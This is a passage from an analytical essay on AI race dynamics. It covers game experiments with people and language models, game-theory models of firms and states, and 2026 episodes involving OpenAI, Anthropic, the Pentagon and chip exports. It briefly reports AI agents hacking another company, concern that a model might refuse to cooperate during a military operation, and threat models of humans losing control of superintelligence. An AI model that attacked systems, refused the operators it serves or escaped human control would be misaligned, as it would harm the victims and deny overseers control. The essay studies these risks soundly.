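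If both players moved safely, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

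In a nine-round race, two players who always move safely get 59 points each. If both always move unsafely and the maximum risk is 60%, they average about 27. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who makes none wins the whole prize and averages about 103. Each player therefore gains by being slightly more reckless than the other, even though both end up worse off if they keep outdoing each other.

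Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues recruited 471 people for *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) and analysed the choices of 338. They also built an evolutionary model in which players copy strategies that earn more, and they report its predictions for the case where players do this reliably. The table's figures for people leave out the first round.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves predicted by the model | Unsafe moves by people |
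|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

People responded to risk far less than the model predicted. The researchers found no difference between the 60% and 90% groups, which was the main comparison they had planned in advance. Participants' choices between gambles in a separate test also did not predict who would move unsafely.

To fit the human data better, Domingos and Han had to make the model much noisier. The model's copying rule has the same formula as logit choice, but it gives the probability that one player adopts another's strategy. In the reliable version, a player has an 88% chance of adopting a strategy that earns 1 point more than their own. In the best-fitting version, the chance is only 52% even when the other strategy earns 10 points more.

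The clearest other pattern in the data was that people tended to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. In a version of the analysis without interactions between the variables, a previous unsafe move by the opponent was associated with about 2.4 times the odds of an unsafe move, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to 70%. Because each move depends on the whole history of the race, this association doesn't prove that one unsafe move causes the next.

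The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had moved safely in a round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result only just reached statistical significance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out each player's first move. After a player had moved unsafely and the opponent safely, a larger lead was instead associated with more unsafe moves.

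People who take more risk when behind may also be optimising. Unsafe moves earn more in every round, and only winners can lose their earnings, so someone who is certain not to win should always move unsafely. Weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take more risk for a similar reason. An experiment would show that fear of falling behind makes people irrational only if it found them taking more risk than their chances of winning justify.

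The groups also differed in more than the risk. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Nationality did not predict unsafe moves, but assigning people to all three groups at the same time would have given stronger evidence. More importantly, a setback in this game wiped out only the earnings of the player who had taken the risk, and the prize was £2. The results are evidence against assuming that people respond precisely to incentives, but they don't show how often an AI company's board would risk a disaster that harmed everyone.

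### Language models in the same game

Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared play in the first five rounds, using 60 records from each model and 340 from people.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
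| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The models also differed from people in ways the averages don't show. The researchers grouped similar records and found eleven common patterns of play. People's records included all eleven, whereas three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's records and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its records fitted none of the eleven patterns. A simulation that used copies of one model to represent many decision-makers would therefore leave out much of the variety among people.

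Some models also responded to risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. A quantal response player with very high precision would behave this way, but the pattern alone doesn't show that the model calculated the best move.

The researchers tested comprehension separately, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but it worked out the state of the game after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. A model can therefore make legal and plausible moves without following the game. We don't know how well the seven models would have done on this test.

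Instructions also had a large effect. In the models that received the full range of descriptions, the share of unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks than when it described the executive as very cautious. A different prompt could therefore lead to a different conclusion about whether a model races.

### What role-play can show

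A role-play game can include options that a two-button experiment leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, four or more teams play governments and technology companies that are developing advanced AI. Each turn, the teams secretly decide how to divide their research effort and choose up to two other actions, which they can invent themselves. A facilitator then decides what happens. With at most two of these actions per turn, teams can't attend to every problem, so the rules include a form of bounded rationality.

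*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects the reflections of three senior facilitators on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators describe races that became unstable, companies whose aims clashed with those of their governments, and crises that abruptly changed the course of a game. Players often made international agreements, which then came under strain, and cybersecurity mattered repeatedly. Most race models fix the list of moves in advance, so they can't show a player proposing a treaty, and many leave out theft.

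This is good evidence that people can think of such moves, and a modeller could use the games to find options missing from a model, but it is poor evidence of how often governments would choose such moves. The designers partly intended the game to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its rules create conditions like a race. The facilitators who decide the consequences of players' actions also later described the patterns. Players also don't lose an election or a company if they choose badly. To learn whether racing makes agreements fail, researchers would need to run many games that differed only in the pressure to race, and have people who didn't know which version they were watching record the results.

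### Rational firms that doubt each other

Even firms that optimise may behave differently if they aren't sure that their rivals optimise too. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. A firm with this preference still has to guess whether its rivals will join.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* shows how much a firm must trust its rival before it stops racing. In the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. A firm that stops cannot restart, and its rival notices only after a random delay. The formulas below come from the model, but the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that disasters occur at a rate of 1 while either firm races, the discount rate is 0.3, and a firm takes 2 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped. A firm's own progress raises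 its profits at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25. The table gives the value of a firm's future profits per unit of current profit.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 3.33 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it notices | 2.05 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it notices | 1.30 |
| Both race until disaster | 0.95 |
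| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.65 |

Suppose both firms expect any rational firm to stop on an agreed date. A firm that waits for confirmation does worse by 3.33 − 2.05 = 1.28 than one that stops on the date if its rival is rational, and better by 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 if its rival isn't. Stopping on the date is worthwhile only if the firm thinks there is at least a 19% chance that its rival is rational. Without an agreed date, a firm that stops first gets 1.30 if its rival is rational and 0.65 if it isn't, compared with 0.95 for racing, so stopping first is worthwhile only if the firm thinks that chance is at least 47%.

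If each firm puts the chance below 19%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 19% and 47%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 47%, stopping at once remains an equilibrium, and two rational firms are unlikely to race forever once trust is high. At 80%, for example, they race forever with a probability of at most 5% in any equilibrium.

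If the average delay falls from 2 to 1, the first threshold rises from 19% to 25%, because a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation. The second falls from 47% to 29%, because a rational rival will follow sooner. The thresholds also depend on the rule that a stop is permanent. If a firm could restart when it saw its rival still racing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, it would lose less by trusting a rival that didn't stop.

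A rational firm that believed AI was harmless would keep racing, like the "irrational" firm in this model, and its rival would have just as much reason to worry. Governments may therefore need to find out what the firms believe about the danger, as well as whether they are competent.

Fudenberg and Koh also compare firms that fully trust each other's rationality with a firm that is always too optimistic. At every moment, the optimist thinks its rival is about to stop, so it overestimates the profit from going further. If the rational firms can immediately see each other stop, they never take the technology further than the optimist would, but they can take it just as far. With one set of the paper's illustrative numbers, a firm whose rival never advanced would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while the optimist would stop after about 3.5. In the equilibrium the paper plots for this case,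 two rational firms also stop at 3.5. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from the stopping point alone whether firms were too optimistic or responding rationally to competition.

### Investors who misjudge the future

Growth models can also depend on good judgement, because somebody has to decide how much to invest. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, links investment in AI to its effects on the world economy. Spending on chips and research increases the computing power available for AI, and better algorithms increase what AI can do with it. This lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for further investment.

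A single planner makes the investment decisions in GATE. It knows how AI will develop and chooses the path of spending that gives people the most welfare over time, with future welfare discounted. Because it can foresee the returns, it invests heavily before AI earns much. With the default settings, it spends far more on AI at the start than companies were spending in 2025.

Real investors may look only a few years ahead. Suppose spending $1 trillion today would return $3 trillion in ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, the return is worth $1.84 trillion today, so the planner invests. An investor who ignores anything beyond the next three years counts the return as zero and does not invest.

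A simpler example than GATE shows how this affects timing. Suppose full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective computing power as AI has today. Well-informed investors fund fivefold growth each year. Short-sighted investors put in less, so computing power only triples each year. Over-optimistic investors believe a 1,000-fold increase will be enough, and they fund tenfold annual growth.

| Investors | Years until full automation |
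|---|---|
| Well-informed | 5.7 |
| Short-sighted | 8.4 |
| Over-optimistic, and keep investing | 4.0 |
| Over-optimistic, but retreat after three years | 8.7 |

After three years, the optimists reach the 1,000-fold increase, but full automation doesn't arrive. If they keep investing at the same rate, automation comes a year later. If they lose confidence and growth falls to 50% a year, the last tenfold increase takes another 5.7 years. Over-optimism can therefore bring automation forward or delay it, depending on how investors react to disappointment, and the two cases look identical for the first three years.

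GATE treats the world as one economy, so it can't predict which country would gain from these mistakes. But if two countries started with equal effective computing power and access to the same technology, the investors' foresight could still separate them. After four years, a country with the well-informed investors in this example would have increased its effective computing power 625-fold, and one with the short-sighted investors 81-fold. The first would then have nearly eight times as much as the second.

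## Have AI firms and governments acted as single, consistent decision-makers?

Experiments with a £2 prize can't show how boards and governments behave when the stakes are high. Recent events are better evidence but harder to interpret.

It takes at least two choices to refute the assumption that an actor optimises, because an analyst can always find preferences that make a single choice look best. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a rule now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If an actor picks A when B is available, it shouldn't later pick B when A is still available, unless its aims, information or circumstances have changed.

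An episode helps us choose between two models only if it was more likely under one than the other. Suppose an outcome had a 10% chance under a single-actor model and a 40% chance under a model of internal bargaining. If the outcome occurs, the odds shift fourfold towards the bargaining model. But if a defender of the single-actor model can then adjust the actor's assumed preferences until the outcome has a 40% chance under that model too, the episode favours neither. Nobody recorded such probabilities before the episodes below, so we can only ask how much a defender has to adjust those preferences to fit each one.

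### OpenAI dismisses and reinstates its chief executive

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He was back within five days, though we would expect a single actor to keep to its decision unless it learned something new about him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and the staff, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. The other three had not changed sides in public, but two of them left the board with Sutskever when Altman returned.

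To predict the outcome of Altman's dismissal, an analyst needed to know what OpenAI's employees wanted and whether they had somewhere else to go. A defender of the single-actor model could reply that the board learned the company might lose nearly all its staff, and that any sensible decision-maker would then reconsider. But this explanation treats the board as the actor and the employees as part of its surroundings, so a defender who uses it can no longer claim that OpenAI was one actor.

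The episode also shows that a firm may lose capability when its staff leave. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much of OpenAI's ability to build new models would have gone with them in a few weeks, without anyone making a new discovery.

OpenAI was unusual, though, because a non-profit board controlled the business and owed no duty to its investors. A typical board answers to shareholders and would probably have consulted the largest ones first. OpenAI also stayed in the race after the crisis under the same leader, who was still in charge in September 2026. Treating the company as one player would have made a model of the race only slightly less accurate, but a model of who controls the company would have failed under that assumption.

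### Anthropic's pledge and the training pauses

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Race models predict something close to this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can respond to each other, the danger has to be greater for one firm to slow down alone than for two to slow down together.

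Six months later, both leading companies did pause some training. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

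A defender of the single-actor model can explain all of this as the choices of one optimising firm. On this account, the incidents raised the firm's estimate of the danger until pausing was worthwhile even if rivals kept going. The pledge and the pauses are consistent because the firm's information changed between them.

Cyert and March's theory, in which a firm attends to whichever problem came up most recently, explains the pauses equally well. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know whether the companies resumed training because the danger had fallen or because the crisis had passed, and outsiders can't observe that.

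Anthropic's next delay is a slightly better test. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would delay initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is evidence against the view that accidents alone drove the delay, although the summer's incidents were recent. Amodei also called six weeks a substantial delay, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic accepted a delay that its February policy may not have required.

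But the delay may have cost the company little. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Amodei published a long essay on regulation at the same time, so the rise doesn't prove that investors approved of the delay. Still, an analyst could easily use it to argue that Anthropic had a commercial motive for caution. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already pointed out that Anthropic reportedly filed for its listing only days before it called for an industry-wide slowdown in June.

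An analyst can therefore explain the same record by assuming that the firm fears catastrophe, wants a good reputation before selling shares, or hopes regulation will slow its rivals. These assumptions lead to different predictions about what the firm will do next.

### Employees who agree with their rivals' employees

In July 2026, employees of competing AI firms signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In the basic race model, each team has a single attitude to its rivals, so we wouldn't expect members of opposing teams to take a common position on the race.

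The letter doesn't refute the model, because the people who signed it don't set their firms' speed. Their position could even match their employers' interests. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms are better off if they slow down together, so a unified firm might welcome its staff organising support for a joint slowdown.

Later reporting is stronger evidence of disagreement inside the firms. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems could be fixed, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Some also feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had added safety requirements that could slow future releases, and Anthropic said it might hold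 back a model even at a commercial cost. These accounts rely on anonymous employees, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter.

Disagreement among staff matters to a race model only if it changes what the firm does. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their way because nearly all threatened to leave together and Microsoft would have hired them. Employees who want the whole industry to slow down have a weaker threat, because joining a rival would speed it up and leaving the industry would cause them to lose their influence over it. The halted rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers can still affect a particular release, though the company's managers may have independently decided to stop it.

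### American chips for China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. If it were a single actor trying to keep its lead in computing power, it would allow a sale only when the money or influence it gained outweighed the help it gave China. Its policy would change gradually as chips aged, and it wouldn't reverse itself repeatedly on the same chip.

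In April 2025, the Trump administration in effect blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits. In July it agreed to allow the sales. The chip had not changed, so the United States appears to have broken Samuelson's rule. But its choices could still have been consistent, because the circumstances had changed. The two countries were negotiating over Chinese exports of rare-earth minerals, and the commerce secretary linked the decision to those talks. The United States may have valued the minerals more than the restriction.

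In December 2025, President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. These terms look like a compromise, but a single actor that wanted both revenue and a lead over China might also have chosen them.

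The positions of those involved are harder to fit into one set of preferences. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that a ban would help Chinese chipmakers. Many members of Congress wanted tighter limits. In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but the final law left out that requirement. In January 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress block chip sales.

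The export bureau was also divided, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Three people told the publication that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). An official can hurry licences while reassuring a Congress that is sceptical of them, but a model with one American actor cannot represent this because it does not treat Congress as a separate audience.

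On 16 November 2026, the administration changed the policy again, issuing rules to keep advanced chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The next day, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The company had replaced Huang as chief executive the week before. The change of leader, the new rules and weak Chinese demand could each explain the decision, so it provides little evidence about which model is right.

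The November rules don't necessarily contradict the H200 licences. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips, and a customer who rents computing power abroad could use newer ones, so a single actor might sell the old chips while withholding the new. The H20 reversal is harder to reconcile with a single-actor model, though the model's defenders can cite the explanation officials gave at the time.

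### China's response to the permitted chips

In a simple race model, a follower short of computing power buys every good chip its rival will sell. China instead restricted imports of the H200 AI chip. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China began admitting some for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, case by case. The United States was understood to allow each firm up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

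A defender can explain this by assuming that China plans further ahead. Suppose imports would immediately raise China's computing power from 100 units to 150, but would slow its own chip industry so that the total then grew by 15% a year instead of 30%. With these invented numbers, China would have more computing power without the imports after about 3.3 years. Its government should therefore refuse the chips if it expects the race to last ten years, but take them if it expects the race to end in two.

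China's choice could therefore be that of a single rational actor, but only one with certain beliefs. If its leaders expected AGI within two years and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, refusing scarce chips would be a strange way to compete. They may expect a longer race, care more about deployment than about being first, or doubt that the United States would keep supplying them. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China promised countermeasures to the November rules. A government that expected such rules had a good reason not to depend on American chips.

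The Chinese state and Chinese companies also wanted different things, since the companies were buying chips that the state wouldn't let in. But the state prevailed, so a model that treats China as a single actor predicts how many chips entered the country better than it describes what Chinese companies wanted. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal similarly argues that the Communist Party is in command even though its interests don't always overlap with those of technology firms.

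### Who sets American policy on AI safety?

Different parts of American government took different approaches to AI safety in 2026. The White House preferred voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing run by the National Security Agency, and in September technology executives met at the White House and promised to "self-police" (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*). In December 2025, Trump had ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

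State legislatures preferred binding rules. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI called the suit unfair. The month before, it had written to the governor to support shutdown controls and annual independent audits.

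The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September, the day after the companies made their promise at the White House. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed prison terms of 20 years for anyone who developed superintelligence.

If the United States were one actor, it would have a single view of how much risk to accept. A defender of the single-actor model could reply that in international rivalry the actor is the federal executive, because California doesn't negotiate with China. The FTC investigation is also less contradictory than it seems, because a government can decline to pass new rules and still enforce existing ones.

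This reply is reasonable for a model of treaties or sabotage, but it fails for one in which each country chooses a safety level, such as the basic two-country race model, because the rules that bind American laboratories may come from California or New York. An analyst who took the White House's position as the American safety level would expect no mandatory incident reports, although both states have required them by law. If the Justice Department defeated those laws in court, the single-actor model would become more accurate even if the White House's aims stayed the same.

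### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Models of rivalry between countries usually count a country's AI firms as part of its power. If that is right, the American government should be able to use the best American AI models for any purpose it considers important. A dispute in early 2026 tested this.

Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified work since 2024. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, also describes export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June and lifted 18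 days later.

At times the government seemed to act on opposite views of Anthropic. Segal notes that the Pentagon designated the company a risk while Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran. The continued use could be consistent with the designation, since a military can't replace a system overnight. In September, the department was preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Export controls are also compatible with the designation, because a government might think a model too unreliable for its own forces and too powerful to give to other forces.

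OpenAI's contracts are harder to explain. OpenAI says its Pentagon work excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, which are close to the two uses Anthropic refused. If the terms are equivalent, the Pentagon accepted from one company what it punished in another. The Pentagon could still have been consistent if the contracts differ in who decides whether a use is allowed, or if it objected to Anthropic's conduct and not its terms. But 17 former national security officials argued in a court filing, covered by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, that Hegseth decided first and found reasons afterwards. They cited the fact that he made the formal determination four days after announcing the result.

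The courts have also disagreed. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" in August. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a hostile motive, but the appeals court held that the second doesn't. The judges accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

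In December 2026, Anthropic remains shut out of Pentagon supply chains while it offers one of its most sensitive products to other public bodies. On 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Anthropic has also opened its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams in the American public sector, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

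Defenders of the usual assumption can reasonably reply that the state can turn to other firms. By May, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems. If Anthropic's best model was three months ahead of the others, excluding it would reduce the Pentagon's effective computing power by a factor of about 1.4 at the recent pace of progress. Ignoring that loss would be a small error in a model of national power. The error would be much larger if one firm were far ahead of the rest, as in models of extreme concentration. It would also be large for any use that all the leading firms refused.

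American companies have the resources to refuse government demands. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but it did not force the company to drop its two limits in the months covered here.

### How Chinese military researchers count American firms

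Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao of what Chinese military writers said about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go. These writers attributed the work of DeepMind, which is based in London, to the American state because an American company owned the laboratory.

The Pentagon dispute shows that the American government couldn't use one firm's technology as it wished, but Xiao's study suggests that Chinese planners might assume it could. If they do, they will overestimate the power available to Washington.

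Still, the study describes what military researchers wrote, and they may not speak for China's leaders. It also predates the dispute. Chinese writers who followed the lawsuits might now distinguish American firms from the American state, or conclude that the government was bringing its firms under control. Someone would have to study their more recent writing to find out.

### Which episodes separate the models?

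The table lists what a defender has to add to the single-actor model to explain each episode.

| Episode | What the defender adds | Does it help to choose between models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | Employees and investors are outside the actor | Yes, strongly, on who controls a firm |
| Anthropic's pledge and the pauses | The firm's estimate of the danger rose | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | The people who signed don't set policy | Very little |
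| American chip controls | Trade bargaining, and chips that aged | A little |
| China's limits on the chips | A longer time horizon | Not on unity, but it does on beliefs about the race |
| American AI safety policy | Only the federal executive counts | Yes, for predicting safety rules |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Other firms can replace Anthropic | Yes, for particular uses and firms far ahead |

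In each of the informative episodes, people or organizations inside the supposed single actor had the power to block or reverse a decision, and they used it. OpenAI's staff could leave, states could pass laws, and Anthropic could decline a contract. Defenders of the single-actor model can save it only by defining the actor more narrowly, but the narrower actor no longer controls the outcome the model was supposed to predict.

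Changes of policy over time are weaker evidence against the single-actor model, because prices, dangers and information also changed. The pauses are consistent with a cautious optimiser, a profit-seeking one or a coalition reacting to its latest crisis. Internal politics explains the chip controls somewhat better, mainly because the H20 decision was reversed so quickly and officials disagreed so openly. But a unified government trading chip licences for minerals might have done the same.

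Also, these episodes attracted attention because somebody disagreed. Companies make thousands of routine decisions in which staff follow instructions, and nobody writes about them. So we can't use this sample to estimate how often firms and governments act as single decision-makers.

Analysts could do better with decisions that haven't been made yet. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Before then, an analyst could write down which safety results would justify resuming and how a rival's new release should affect the decision. If Anthropic resumed right after a competitor's launch with those results still missing, the analyst couldn't attribute the decision to caution alone without changing the preferences they had written down.

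## What do arguments for deterrence and for a moratorium require of governments?

Governments will have to respond to a rival's AI project before they know what it can do. Four works on superintelligence describe governments in much the same way, as single actors that care most about survival, but reach different conclusions about what governments will or should do. The differences come mainly from their assumptions about inspections, how bad a catastrophe would be and how a lead grows.

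### Similar states, different conclusions

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage a rival's superintelligence project because the rival could use its AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Sabotage is also fairly easy, since insiders can tamper with training data and hackers can attack a data centre's cooling. Burying the data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that understands this won't try for dominance, because it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped.

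Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions about superintelligence and rational states made by advocates of an American race to build it, and argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea. A rival that expected the United States to gain a military advantage from superintelligence might attack first. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions.

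In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one-ninth. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

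Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, expect that without international coordination, superpowers will race to develop AI with heavy state support. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, a stronger claim than the feedback in Sytsma's model supports. In their account, the race then ends with one state dominating the world, humans losing control of AI, or a laggard starting a major war to stop the leader. Smaller countries can do little except ally with a superpower, and they lose their autonomy even if it wins.

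In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, the case for a moratorium depends mainly on how much worse governments think it would be to lose control of AI than to lose the race.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Amadori and colleagues assume no coordination, so their forecast isn't evidence that coordination would fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* and Katzke and Futerman agree that a bid for dominance invites attack. They disagree mostly about whether states could check that their rivals had stopped.

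### Why a state in decline might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which both states can see a good settlement but can't trust each other to keep it.

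A commitment problem can lead to a preventive attack, meaning an attack by a state that expects to be weaker later. The rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this. Let d be the fraction of the disputed benefits that a war would destroy, and let D be the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

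D(1 − d) > d.

For example, suppose a war would destroy a fifth of what countries A and B are disputing. A's chance of winning is 40% now and will be 80% next year. If B fights now, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the total. If it waits, A can demand the 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 it would then expect from a war, which leaves B with 0.36. B therefore attacks. Both countries would prefer a permanent equal split to a war now, from which A expects only 0.32, but B knows that A would demand more once it was stronger. If A's chance were going to rise only to 60%, B would keep 0.52 by waiting and wouldn't attack. B would be indifferent between attacking and waiting if A's chance were going to rise by 25 percentage points, to 65%.

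The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If A's chance rose by 5 points a year for eight years, it would still reach 80%, but no single year's rise would be large enough to make B attack. A lead that grows within months is therefore more likely to cause a war than one that reaches the same size over decades. A model with fixed capabilities leaves out this cause of war because no actor in it expects to become weaker.

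Powell's condition also implies that no shift in power can justify an attack if war would destroy more than half of what is at stake, as a nuclear war might. But the condition assumes that a later war would be just as destructive, and a state with superintelligence might be able to win with little destruction. If B waited, it would then keep nothing, so even a very destructive war now could look better.

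A rising state can sometimes reduce the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon gives the example of European powers that gained territory and let their rivals make compensating gains. An AI leader might similarly share computing power or limit its largest training runs.

The historical evidence for preventive war is mixed. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and this made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon notes that they also seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so he doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more important of the two.

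Fearon assumes that states are unitary. Powell does too in most of his models, but he also describes a war that two unitary states would have avoided. Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 100 units, a war would again destroy a fifth of them, and each state has an even chance of winning. Both states then prefer peace as long as State 1 gets between 40 and 60. But State 1 has a ruling party and an opposition. Whichever party is in power keeps 80% of what the state has, and the other gets 20%. The ruling party has a 40% chance of staying in power if it settles, and a 90% chance if it fights and wins.

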